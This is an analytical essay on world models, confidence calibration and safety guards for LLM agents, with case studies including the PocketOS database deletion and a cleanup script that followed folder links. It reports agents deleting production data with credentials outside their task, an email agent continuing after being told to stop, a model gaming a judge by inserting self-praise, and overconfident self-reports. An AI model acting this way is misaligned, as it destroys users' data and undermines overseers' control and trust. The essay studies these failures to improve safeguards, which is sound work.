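The simplest training method shows the model what really happened and teaches it to reproduce the text word for word. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes an alternative that rewards predictions for having the right meaning:

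1. The model attempts each training task several times. The researchers cut the records into examples, each with a history, an action and the state that followed.
2. They discard most of the examples that a quickly trained helper model can already predict.
3. For each remaining example, the model reasons about the action and writes down the next state that it expects.
4. A separate program converts the predicted and real texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. If the two lists are close enough, the prediction earns a reward of 1, and otherwise 0.
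5. Reinforcement learning makes the kinds of reasoning that earned rewards more likely.

The environment supplies the right answer, so no human has to label anything. The training reportedly improves how well the model acts. Its success rate in ALFWorld rose from 13.0 to 32.6 percent, and a different model's rate on τ²-Bench, a customer-service test, rose from 31.9 to 38.8 percent. Training on exact wording with the same data reduced success in ALFWorld to 2.8 percent. A control model rewarded only for using the right format reached 15.1 percent, so most of the gain came from learning to predict.

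A reward for similar meaning can fail to distinguish harmful outcomes from harmless ones. "The backup finished and the old files are safe" and "the backup finished and the old files are gone" are similar texts, so if the similarity threshold is low, an agent could be rewarded for predicting either one when the other happened.

The Qwen team found that when a language model judged their model's predictions, their model learned to insert praise for itself, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", because the judge scored such text higher. This is a particularly serious problem in a model that is supposed to warn of failures. The team countered it by checking some predictions with ordinary code and by requiring an exact match wherever the output was fully determined.

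Rewarding a single predicted state also discourages the model from predicting rare outcomes. Suppose the delivery robot's predictor learns from trips of which 2 percent end in an injury. If it always predicts a safe trip, it earns the reward 98 percent of the time. If it predicts an injury at random on 2 percent of trips, it earns the reward only 0.98² + 0.02², or about 96 percent of the time, so its best strategy is never to predict an injury. It can therefore be 98 percent accurate and still omit the only outcome that matters to the ethical evaluation, which it can include only by giving a probability.

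### Agents that overestimate their chances

Most research on the probabilities that agents state is about whether they will succeed at a task. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 programming tasks that required changes to real software. They then asked each model to estimate the probability that a solution by the same model was correct. When a model reviewed the finished work, its average estimate was far too high:

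| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Before any work had begun, Gemini's estimates averaged 99 percent.

An error of this size can reverse a decision. Suppose that accepting a correct solution without human review saves an hour, and accepting a wrong one wastes two hours. At a 77 percent chance of success, accepting without review saves 0.31 hours on average (0.77 − 2 × 0.23 = 0.31). At 22 percent, it wastes 1.34 hours on average (0.22 − 2 × 0.78 = −1.34).

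The average estimate would be easy to correct. For GPT-5.2 Codex, Kaddour and colleagues found that rescaling the stated probabilities with a standard formula reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. This error is the average gap between stated confidence and observed success across groups of similar estimates. But rescaling doesn't help the owner identify which solutions are good. If Gemini's estimate had been 22 percent every time, it would have been perfectly calibrated on average but useless for deciding which solutions to review.

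The usual measure of how well a model's estimates separate successes from failures is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The models scored between 0.51 and 0.58 when they reviewed finished work, and slightly better, between 0.53 and 0.64, before the work began, although they had less information then. The differences could be due to chance, but they go in the same direction for all three models. The researchers suggest that a finished solution that looks plausible raises a model's estimate even when the solution is wrong.

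The three models became less confident as they worked, but for two of them the drop didn't help identify failures, because it was about the same in successful and failed attempts. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58 percent a quarter of the way through to 17 percent at three-quarters, which was below its real success rate. Its confidence fell slightly more in successful attempts than in failed ones.

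Asking the reviewer to look for bugs before giving an estimate helped somewhat. The share of failed solutions given an estimate of at least 70 percent fell from 72 to 45 percent. GPT-5.2 Codex lowered its estimates for good and bad solutions by about the same amount. Gemini and Claude lowered theirs more for bad solutions, though the sample was too small to be sure of the difference.

A low estimate can also mean that the instructions were unclear. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) therefore has agents report their confidence in an action separately from their doubt about what the user wants. In tests where half the requests lacked important details, these agents were better at recognising when to ask for clarification.

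### Training agents to predict failure

In October 2026, Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained an agent to make better forecasts. At every step of a task, the agent states its confidence c that the attempt will eventually succeed. When the attempt ends, Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and each step earns a reward based on

1 − (c − Y)²

If the true probability of success is p and the agent forecasts c, the average reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)². The forecast affects only the last term, so the average reward is highest when c equals p. Unlike a reward for naming the right outcome, this one favours an accurate probability. When p = 0.2, the average reward is 0.84 for a forecast of 0.2, 0.80 for a forecast of 0, and about 0.52 for a forecast of 0.77.

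Hathidara trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 in ALFWorld with four variants of this reward. The calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the agent still completed about a fifth of its tasks. Much of the improvement came from learning that success was rare. Only 5.7 percent of steps belonged to successful attempts, probably because failed attempts last longer. An agent that predicted a 5.7 percent chance of success at every step would have had a calibration error close to zero.

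The agent learned to do more than forecast the average. For the first three steps, the chance that it gave a higher forecast to a step from a successful attempt than to one from a failed attempt rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. In one check before training, it forecast exactly 50 percent at the first step of all 64 tasks. After training, its first forecasts distinguished easier tasks from harder ones.

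The training did not detectably improve its ability to tell good attempts from bad ones at the same task. In TextWorld this ability did improve, but mostly at the first step, and the gain disappeared when measured over the whole attempt. This limits how much the forecasts can help an agent choose between actions. The agent needs to know how its chances differ between two actions, and knowing that the task is hard lowers the forecast for both.

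### Success and side effects

An agent can accurately forecast whether it will complete a task without forecasting the side effects. In *World of Workflows*, GPT-5.1 completed 11 of 50 longer tasks when it saw only the usual responses to its commands. In 10 of those 11, it broke one of the rules it had been given, such as a limit on how many faults one employee may have to deal with. A forecast of a 22 percent chance of success would have been perfectly calibrated, but the agent's owner would have learned nothing from it about the broken rules.

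Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 tasks and broke a rule in 14 of them. Gupta and colleagues built the tasks from sequences of commands designed to trigger violations and told the agents to follow the steps in order, so violations would be less common in ordinary use.

Conversely, a low forecast of success can make an attempt seem more dangerous than it is, because an agent may fail to fix a program but leave everything as it was.

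Engineers could use Hathidara's reward to train forecasts of side effects by letting Y record whether a particular harm occurred. But someone would have to decide which harms to record and then look for them, whereas the task already includes a test of success. The reward also gives little incentive for accuracy when the harm is rare. The delivery robot's forecast of 0.005, when the true risk is 0.02, is wrong enough to make it choose the wrong route, but would lower this reward by an average of only 0.015², or 0.000225, compared with a perfect forecast.

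### Acting on a prediction

An accurate forecast prevents harm only if it changes what the agent does. Gupta and colleagues tested something close to this by showing agents a log of every database change after each command, so the agents no longer had to predict hidden effects. The share of tasks completed without breaking a rule rose from 2–8 percent to 14–30 percent, but most attempts still failed. The agents lost track of the changes as the logs grew longer, and they generally didn't try to undo violations. Some tasks were impossible to complete within the rules, and no model recognised this, despite instructions to report such cases.

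Training in prediction may also lead an agent to use its predictions. The Qwen team describes a terminal task in which an email server kept rejecting a mailing list's address. Before training, the model wrongly predicted that changing the delivery route would be enough, and tried variations of that idea until time ran out. After training, it predicted that the rejection would happen before the server looked at the route, so it changed the list of valid recipients instead and solved the task. The model's success rate on these tasks rose from 33 to 40 percent. The team attributes the gain to better predictions, but the training could also have improved other skills. To test the explanation directly, the team would have to change a prediction and see whether the action changed.

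Developers can also make the agent's action depend on a prediction. In WebShop, a purchase ends the task and the agent can't undo it. Li and colleagues had a trained predictor simulate each purchase first, and the agent could buy only if the predictor expected success. With up to two checks per task, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 18 to 33 percent, and GPT-5's from 51 to 53 percent.

More checks didn't always help. GPT-4-turbo's rate was only 26 percent with up to 50 checks. The researchers think repeated checking changes the agent's behaviour until the predictor no longer fits it. The optimizer's curse may also contribute, since an agent that keeps proposing purchases until one passes is more likely to find one that the predictor wrongly approves.

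### SafePred

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEPRED*, use the same idea to prevent harm with SafePred, a guard for agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. They give the example of an agent that changes a computer's built-in version of the programming language Python so that one project will run. The project works, but programs that need the old version break, and the owner may have to reinstall the operating system. A guard that checks only whether the command looks dangerous would probably allow the command.

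SafePred checks each action before the agent takes it. A language model reads the proposed action, the task, the agent's plan and recent steps, a list of safety policies, and a text description of the screen. It then writes a short-term prediction of what will change on the screen and a long-term prediction of whether the action will help or obstruct the task and whether it will be hard to undo. The model doesn't simulate the steps in between, because Chen and colleagues consider long simulations unreliable.

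The model next lists any policies that the predicted consequences would violate, and a fixed rule turns the list into a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, SafePred blocks the action, explains the problem and has the agent revise its plan. The score reflects how serious the violations are rather than the probability of harm, so it can't be compared directly with a limit such as one injury in 100 trips.

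The tests of SafePred used GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the guard. They included 100 computer tasks from two categories of the OS-Harm benchmark, one involving malicious instructions and the other the agent's own bad decisions. WASP has 84 tasks in which web pages contain malicious instructions. HarmonyGuard is an earlier guard that judges actions without predicting their consequences.

| | No guard | HarmonyGuard | SafePred |
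|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm, followed the policies | 87% | 93% | 99% |
| OS-Harm, completed the task | 22% | 24% | 35% |
| WASP, followed the policies | 54.8% | 92.9% | 97.6% |
| WASP, completed the task | 63.1% | 76.2% | 97.6% |

SafePred improved safety without making the agent less useful, which is hard for a guard to do. But most of these tasks involve immediate dangers. Only 44, all in OS-Harm, test delayed harm, such as insecure code or a password saved in plain text. The agent followed the policies in 41 of the 44 without a guard and in all 44 with SafePred. If three violations were distributed at random among the 88 runs, all three would occur in unguarded runs about 12 percent of the time. The evidence is weaker still because the 44 tasks consist of 22 tasks and a variant of each.

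A general safety instruction in the agent's prompt also prevented all three violations, but the agent then completed only one of the 44 tasks. It completed about 11 with SafePred and 10 without a guard. (The paper lists SafePred's rate on these tasks as 35 percent, but that is the figure for all 100 OS-Harm tasks, and its other results imply 25 percent.) When the researchers removed the long-term prediction, compliance fell to 93 percent, about the same as without a guard. A drop is expected if the prediction works, but the difference is again only about three tasks.

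Prediction helped less when guards only had to label individual actions as safe or unsafe. SafePred labeled 90.6 percent correctly and HarmonyGuard 89.5 percent. Much of SafePred's advantage may therefore come from the advice it gives after blocking an action. Removing its revised plans reduced both task completion and compliance.

The guard also made tasks take about three times as long, roughly the same as with HarmonyGuard, and use almost twice as much text. A much smaller guard model that the researchers trained achieved 94 percent compliance on OS-Harm, but task completion was only 23 percent. Its training examples came from the same set of tasks.

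None of these results directly measures whether SafePred's predictions were correct. If the guard blocks an action because it predicts damage, nobody finds out whether the damage would have happened. The researchers could check by running blocked actions on a disposable copy of the computer and comparing the results with the predictions.

SafePred's remaining failures came mainly from malicious text on the screen that the model treated as a harmless warning. Chen and colleagues blame unclear policies for some of these failures. The policies in their tests came from the papers that introduced OS-Harm and WASP, so the guard was given in advance the kinds of harm to look for. In ordinary use, a guard could correctly predict that an action will block a fire exit and still allow it because no policy mentions fire exits.

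## A coding agent that deleted a production database

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. A guard like SafePred is meant to block this kind of irreversible command. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published a long account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

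### From a credential mismatch to an empty database

The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the software where developers test changes before customers see them. It found that a login credential didn't match and, though nobody had asked it to delete anything, tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company.

To do that, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that lets one program give commands to another company's service. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but Railway accepted it for other commands too. The agent sent a single command to delete the volume, and Railway did so without asking for confirmation. According to Crane, this took nine seconds. The volume held the production data, the live records that PocketOS's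 customers depended on.

Deleting the volume also deleted its backups. Railway's help page *Backups* lists this among its caveats: "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, which had none of the reservations or sign-ups made since. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of people who arrived to collect cars, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

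Railway recovered the data on Sunday. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that, according to both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, the recovery took 30 minutes once Cooper was involved. But Crane's post describes alerting Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion and getting a reply, so the 30 minutes came after a wait of about two days.

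### What the founder, the provider and the agent each said

Railway's account comes mainly from a blog post by its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent's account is the text it produced when Crane asked why it had deleted the volume.

| | Crane | Railway | The agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the deletion | The agent chose it on its own initiative | The agent's interpretation of its task drifted | It guessed that the deletion would affect only staging |
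| Reach of the token | Every token has full powers, and nothing warned him | Narrower tokens existed, but the setup steps didn't make the choice obvious | No comment |
| Lack of a safeguard | Railway's API deletes without confirmation | An old part of the API lacked the 48-hour delay that the dashboard had | It should have asked first |
| Backups | Railway kept them in the same volume | They only looked unavailable, and off-site copies existed | No comment |

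Abdelwahab and Crane are each partly right about tokens. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, and PocketOS's token had wider access than any of these. But those limits only restrict where a token works, and Crane also wanted limits on what it can do. A token for managing the domains of live services may well need access to the production project. If so, a narrower token could presumably have deleted the same volume.

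Railway had off-site copies and used them, but a customer had little reason to count on them. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer had lost production data through the same command. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), the user antjanlaban describes having two volumes attached in the same place, which stopped the database from starting, and deleting the wrong one. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour recovery window covered only deletions made through the dashboard, and that API deletions were immediate and permanent. Railway has since added the delay to API deletions.

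That earlier accident also counts against one of Abdelwahab's explanations. He writes that a human knows production and staging differ, while an agent often doesn't, or has a wrong model of the difference. No doubt antjanlaban knew the difference in general, but the mistake was mixing up two particular volumes, which people do too.

### How much the confession shows

In its unusually frank statement, the agent admitted that it had guessed and had failed to check whether the two environments shared the volume, read Railway's documentation, or ask Crane. It also quoted a rule against destructive commands from its instructions. As quoted, the rule is about Git, a program that keeps the history of a software project, so it applies to deleting a storage volume only by analogy.

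This is weak evidence of what the agent estimated before it acted, although Crane treats it as a confession. The model wrote it after the database was gone, in answer to a question that made clear something had gone badly wrong. A model is likely to answer such a question with an apology that lists broken rules, whatever it had estimated beforehand. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* points out that agents also tend to tell users what they want to hear. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution about the same story because some of the details come from the chatbot.

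"I guessed" also fits at least three different situations. The agent may have put the chance of harming production close to zero. It may have put it at 30 percent and gone ahead anyway. Or it may never have considered the question, and so had no estimate to report later. How much blame the agent deserves depends a great deal on which of these happened, and we can't tell that from the confession.

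The session log would be better evidence. It would show whether the agent had opened the documentation or looked up the volume, and any reasoning it wrote before the command. Crane's post reproduces the command and the confession but not the steps in between. An investigator can also restore the session to the moment before the deletion and run it a hundred times in an isolated copy of the system. In some runs the investigator would ask the agent how likely the volume is to hold production data, and in others only watch what it does. The reruns would show only how the model typically behaves at that point, since the original run may have been unusual.

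### A cleanup script that followed folder links

In a second case, from September 2026, the agent left a more useful record because it wrote a script to do the deleting. TechRadar's *I broke something* retells the story from a Reddit post that has since disappeared. A developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to make 11 repairs to software that analyses historical stock options data, and told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten repairs went well. For the eleventh, the agent had to rebuild a test copy of the project. The existing program couldn't refresh the old copy in place, so the agent wrote its own script to clear it out.

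The old copy contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions. A junction looks like a folder in Windows but points to a folder somewhere else, and these pointed to the developer's live files. The script followed the junctions and deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, 48,218 of them live. It also deleted the stored contents of the local Git history, so Git could still list thousands of file names but couldn't restore the files. The agent noticed the damage itself and told the developer to stop and read its message.

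The reports differ on what went wrong in the script. According to Volný's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, the agent had written it to avoid following symbolic links, but a Windows junction is a different kind of link. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* describes a safeguard that protected the junctions themselves but not the folders beneath them. In both versions, the agent had partly accounted for the danger, because it wrote a safeguard.

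So this was an error in a transition estimate. The agent had identified deleting live files through a link as a possible outcome, but it overestimated the chance that its safeguard would prevent that. If Volný's explanation is correct, the script also got the state wrong when it ran, because it treated each junction as an ordinary folder.

The PocketOS deletion looks more like an error about the starting state, if the agent's explanation is accurate. The command did what it does to any volume, but the agent was wrong about which volume it was deleting. The loss of the backups may have been a missing outcome, since nothing in the explanation suggests that the agent considered it. Crane's own model was incomplete too, because he didn't know when he stored the token that anyone could use it to delete a volume.

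The agent's confidence may also have come from a correlation in its training data. Engineers who delete a staging volume have usually checked what it is first, so most such deletions in records of their work turn out well. A model trained on those records could learn that deletion is safe without learning to check. This is speculation, and the log alone isn't enough to confirm it.

### When checking first is worthwhile

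Looking up the volume would have taken the agent very little time. Whether a check like that is worth making depends on three quantities: the chance p that the agent is wrong, the loss L if it acts on the mistake, and the cost c of the check. Let B be the benefit of the deletion if the volume really is disposable, and suppose that the check always reveals the truth. The expected values are then:

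- Delete at once: (1 − p)B − pL
- Check first, and delete only if it is safe: (1 − p)B − c

The benefit is the same in both lines, so checking is better whenever pL > c.

With invented numbers, measured in hours of work, suppose that the check costs 0.1 hours, or six minutes:

| If the agent deletes the wrong volume | Loss | Checking is worthwhile when p is above |
|---|---|---|
| The customer can undo the deletion | 2 hours | 5 percent |
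| The customer restores a recent copy kept elsewhere | 20 hours | 0.5 percent |
| The data are gone for good | 500 hours | 0.02 percent |

In the last case, the agent would have to be more than 99.98 percent sure to justify skipping a six-minute check. Safeguards that make mistakes reversible therefore also reduce how much checking is worthwhile. Railway's new 48-hour delay does this, and an up-to-date copy on GitHub would too, but the developer in the second case admitted he didn't have one.

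Few checks catch every mistake. A check that catches a mistake with probability q is worthwhile when pqL > c, so one that misses half of all mistakes is worthwhile only when pL > 2c. Small-scale tests often miss mistakes. According to TechRadar, Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, tried an email agent on a small practice inbox, where it behaved well, but on her real inbox it began deleting and archiving hundreds of messages and continued after she told it to stop. A much better check was available for the cleanup script. The agent could have had the script list the files it was about to delete, and a list of 55,550 files from a folder that held 7,332 would have revealed the problem.

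More seriously, the rule relies on the agent's own estimate of p. Suppose the agent puts its chance of being wrong at 1 in 10,000. With a possible loss of 500 hours, the check seems to save 0.05 hours on average and take 0.1, so the agent skips it. If agents this confident are actually wrong once in 100 times, the check would have saved 5 hours on average. An overconfident agent can therefore follow the rule and still skip the checks it needs, and language-model agents tend to be overconfident about their own work.

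A designer can avoid this problem by taking p from a record of past mistakes instead of from the agent, or by requiring a check before any irreversible command, however sure the agent is. Checking every command would be wasteful. An agent that runs 1,000 commands a day would need 100 hours of six-minute checks, mostly for actions like opening a file that risk very little.

### Degree of blameworthiness

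An agent can be wrong without deserving much blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, offer a way to measure the difference. Let a be the action the agent took, a′ an alternative, and φ the bad outcome. The first step is to ask how much more likely the action made the outcome, according to a probability distribution that describes the agent's beliefs before it acted:

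δ = max(0, P(φ if the agent does a) − P(φ if the agent does a′))

The second step makes an allowance for cost. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, doing nothing made Tom's death certain when Bob could have prevented it, so δ is 1. Yet few people would blame Bob much. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore reduce the figure when the alternative is more costly than the action:

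degree of blameworthiness relative to a′ = δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

Here c is the expected cost of an action to the agent, such as time, effort or danger. Whoever judges the agent chooses N, which must be larger than the cost of any available action. The larger N is, the less an alternative's cost excuses the agent. The degree of blameworthiness for the outcome is the highest value calculated for any alternative, and it lies between 0 and 1.

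Take φ to be the loss of PocketOS's production data. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that checking first would have reduced the chance of this to zero, that it costs 0.1 hours more than deleting at once, and that N is 10. The allowance for cost is then (10 − 0.1)/10 = 0.99. The result depends almost entirely on what the agent believed:

| The agent's belief | Chance of losing the data if it deletes at once | Degree of blameworthiness |
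|---|---|---|
| It suspects that the volume is shared with production | 0.3 | 0.297 |
| It is almost sure that the volume is only for staging | 0.001 | 0.00099 |

Under the formula, an agent that is certain an outcome won't happen gets zero blame for it. If the agent never considered the outcome, the formula can't be applied unless the investigator assigns the outcome a probability of zero. That would give the least blame to the agent that thought least about what its action might do.

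The second row is also odd because the definition gives the agent almost no blame, even though by its own estimate it had good reason to check. The agent was almost sure, but under the rule for checking, a 0.001 risk of losing 500 hours makes a check worth 0.5 hours, five times as long as it takes. The formula measures how much the agent thought it could change the probability of the outcome and leaves out how bad the outcome is. A 0.001 risk of deleting a company's records and a 0.001 risk of deleting a temporary file therefore produce the same number, so anyone comparing the two has to weigh severity separately.

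Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also separate blame from intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it wouldn't have taken the action had the action made no difference to that outcome. The PocketOS agent deleted the volume, apparently to fix a credential problem, and would presumably have sent the same command if the production data had been safe elsewhere. By this definition, it intended to delete the volume but not to destroy the company's records.

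The formula uses only probabilities and costs, so it doesn't show whether a program can deserve blame at all. People can still use it to compare two designs, or as one step in judging whoever built or deployed the agent.

### Ignorance as an excuse

An agent shouldn't escape blame because it was careless enough to feel sure. The standard reply is that ignorance can itself be blameworthy. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give two examples. A man drinks several bottles of beer, drives off believing that an accident is unlikely, and runs over a pedestrian. A doctor gives a drug to a patient with a heart condition, and the patient dies. The doctor sincerely believed the drug was harmless, because he was too lazy to read the literature that warned of its danger to such patients. In both cases, they would replace the person's own probabilities with better ones, which for the doctor are those he would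 have had if he had done the reading. Their definition accepts whatever distribution the judge considers appropriate.

For PocketOS, suppose a quick look at the volume would have raised the agent's estimated probability of losing production data from 0.001 to 0.95. The degree of blameworthiness then rises from 0.00099 to 0.94, even though what the agent believed when it acted is the same.

The difficulty is then deciding what the agent should have known. In its confession, the agent blamed itself for not reading the documentation, but that might not have been enough. From the help page on backups, it would have learned that the backups would be deleted too, but not which volume held the production data. Railway's general description of environments could even have made it more confident. Abdelwahab describes them as a way to separate production from staging "so an action in one doesn't reach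 into another", which is close to what the agent says it guessed. The agent needed the record of that particular volume.

Philosophers also disagree about where the blame belongs. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), Holly Smith calls the earlier failure, such as the doctor's failure to read, a "benighting act", and asks whether he is to blame only for that or also for the harm he later does unwittingly. If he is to blame only for the earlier failure, two doctors who skipped the same reading are equally to blame, even if only one loses a patient. On that view, a coding agent's fault lies in the decision not to check, and the fault is the same when the volume turns out to be disposable. Engineers who want safer agents have a practical reason to take this view, because skipped checks are far more common than disasters and give them much more to learn from.

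### Jackson's three drugs

This reflects a dispute over what makes an action right. The best-known test case is from the philosopher Frank Jackson's *Decision-theoretic Consequentialism and the Nearest and Dearest Objection* (1991). Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will almost certainly relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

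Nearly everyone agrees that Jill should prescribe drug A. If a complete cure is worth 10, partial relief 8 and death −1,000 (invented values), then A is worth about 8, and B and C are each worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1,000, or −495. The case is a problem for the view that right action depends on the facts. Since either B or C is in fact the best drug, that view implies that A is certainly the wrong choice and that Jill knows it, even though she should prescribe A.

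Defenders of the factual view can reply that Jill acts wrongly but without blame. They can also point out that a colleague who knows that B is the cure would tell Jill she ought to prescribe B, and he would seem to be answering the same question she is asking. But Jill has to decide before the colleague arrives, and "prescribe whichever drug will cure the patient" doesn't help her.

Jackson himself judged the choice by the probabilities the agent assigns at the time. This gives the right answer for Jill, but it also allows for carelessness. If the doctor had convinced herself on a whim that B was the cure, prescribing it would have been right. A third view judges the choice by the evidence available to her, regardless of what she concluded from it, so prescribing B on a whim would be wrong. This view leaves open how hard she has to look for evidence, for instance if the answer is in a file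 down the corridor. One possible limit, based on the rule for checking, is that evidence counts as available if, given what she already knew, getting it was worth the time and effort.

The deletion has the same structure as Jackson's case, with checking in the place of drug A. In hours of work, with a benefit of 1 for solving the credential problem (also invented):

| Action | If the volume holds only test data | If it holds production data |
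|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | +1 | −500 |
| Leave it alone | 0 | 0 |
| Check first | +0.9 | −0.1 |

Checking never gives the best outcome, because the agent could save six minutes by deleting a disposable volume immediately or leaving a production volume alone. But if the chance of production data is 0.1, checking has an expected value of 0.8, compared with 0 for leaving the volume alone and −49.1 for deleting it without checking. Under a standard based only on the facts, checking would never be the right action, which seems a strong reason not to train or grade agents by that standard.

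The three views also lead to different judgments when an agent is lucky. Suppose the volume had held only test data. Deleting it would have been right according to the facts, and also according to the agent's beliefs if the agent was sure enough. It would still have been wrong according to the available evidence, because the agent could easily have checked what the volume held and a mistake could have destroyed a great deal. An operator who reviews only the incidents that end badly is judging agents by the facts, perhaps without meaning to.

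### Inspecting what a system knew

All these judgements depend on what the agent believed or had reason to believe. Nashed and colleagues think a transition-aware system can bear responsibility equivalent to a person's, because an investigator can look this up in its model.

For an agent with an explicit model, the claim is largely sound. The delivery robot's file gives a 0.005 chance of injury in the corridor and zero on the slow route. An investigator can put those numbers into Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula and get a δ of 0.005, before adjusting for the cost of the slow route. With the true risk of 0.02, δ is four times as large. The difference between the two values is a fair measure of how much the verdict depends on the robot's wrong estimate. The next step is to find out who entered the 0.005 figure and what they could have known.

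Even here, inspection has limits. The investigator can tell whether the knowledge was full only by comparing the model with the world, which requires knowing about outcomes the model leaves out. Nashed and colleagues give the example of a meal planner that finds the best meal within its model, which optimises nutrition but ignores allergies, religious restrictions, cost and taste. An investigator could see from the file that allergies are missing, but not whether the designers forgot them or left them out deliberately. Nashed and colleagues observe that designers rarely explain or justify such omissions to users, and that even keeping track of them can be hard. They want standards that would require designers to state these omissions.

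The claim doesn't carry over to the PocketOS agent, because it had no transition model that anyone could inspect. A language model's knowledge is spread across billions of numbers that its developers can't read as probabilities. If someone had asked Claude Opus 4.6 beforehand whether deleting a storage volume can destroy its backups, it might well have said yes, but that wouldn't show that it used that information in its decision. The closest equivalent would be to require the agent to write down a prediction before each irreversible command, which an investigator could then compare with the result. The agent might not act on its prediction, but the record would date from before the accident.

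### Users, developers and providers

Nobody involved in the PocketOS case wanted the agent to delete the database, and several people could have prevented it. Crane argued that Railway's failures were worse than Cursor's. Many users on X thought PocketOS was as much to blame as either company, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

The formula for blameworthiness gives surprisingly low values when responsibility is divided like this. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a fishery that will collapse if more than a few boats overfish. A fisherman who expects all the others to overfish can't change the outcome, so his degree of blameworthiness is close to zero, and so is everyone else's. But the group, treated as a single agent, has a degree of blameworthiness close to 1, because together the fishermen could have saved the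 fishery.

Safeguards produce a similar result when each party relies on the others. Suppose an agent is about to delete the wrong database, and the user, the agent's developer and the hosting company can each install a safeguard that would certainly stop it. Each assumes that the other two safeguards will independently fail one time in ten, so each expects a 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01, probability of loss if it neglects its own. If all three neglect theirs, the loss is certain, but their individual degrees of blameworthiness add up to at most 0.03. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner don't have a settled way to divide the group's blame among its members, but they suggest that an earlier definition of responsibility, by Chockler and Halpern, could help.

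The reply about ignorance also applies to the three companies, each of which should have had better estimates. Railway had particularly strong evidence. A customer had already lost production data through the same command, and the safeguard can't have taken much work to add, because the dashboard already had it and Railway added it to the API within days. Cooper told Leib that the improvements were already in development, which makes the delay easier to understand but also suggests that Railway knew they were needed.

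Crane could have kept a recent copy of the data with another company, a precaution that doesn't depend on knowing what any particular token can do. His customers, the rental firms, suffered most of the immediate harm but had no say in these decisions. They may not even have known that an agent was working on the software.

Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) found no public statement from Cursor or Anthropic in the days after the deletion. Crane's main complaint against Cursor was that it advertised protection against destructive commands, but the rules meant to restrain the agent were only text for the model to read. He wanted safeguards that the agent couldn't get past by ignoring an instruction, such as a confirmation by text message or email. An agent's developers can also find out how often its confident guesses are wrong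 more easily than any single customer can. PocketOS saw one such guess, but a company with many thousands of users could collect enough of them to estimate p realistically.

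## A guard that averages over rival models of the world

A coding agent that skips a check because its confidence is high needs a separate estimate of the risk. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guard that keeps many theories of how the world works and weights each by how well it explains the data. Before the agent acts, the guard estimates the probability of harm under every theory that still has enough weight. If any of these probabilities is above a limit, the guard rejects the action. SafePred, by contrast, relied on one model's prediction.

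In the simplest case, a theory is a transition function, so the guard has several rival versions of T.

### Three theories about one corridor

Suppose the delivery robot's guard limits the risk of injury to 0.01 per trip and uses three theories about the crowded corridor. In the first theory, people always step aside. In the second, some of them misjudge the robot's speed. In the third, which is true, the brakes are also weak on polished floors. The guard starts by giving the theories equal weight, then receives the log of 100 trips by an identical robot, none of which hurt anyone.

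Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the theory gave to those 100 safe trips, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1:

| Theory | Risk per trip | Chance of 100 safe trips | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| People step aside | 0.001 | 0.905 | 0.55 |
| People misjudge the speed | 0.005 | 0.606 | 0.37 |
| The brakes are weak | 0.02 | 0.133 | 0.08 |

The verdict now depends on how the guard combines the theories:

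| Rule | Risk it uses | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the likeliest theory | 0.001 | Permitted |
| Take the weighted average | 0.004 | Permitted |
| Take the highest risk among theories with a weight of at least 0.05 | 0.02 | Forbidden |

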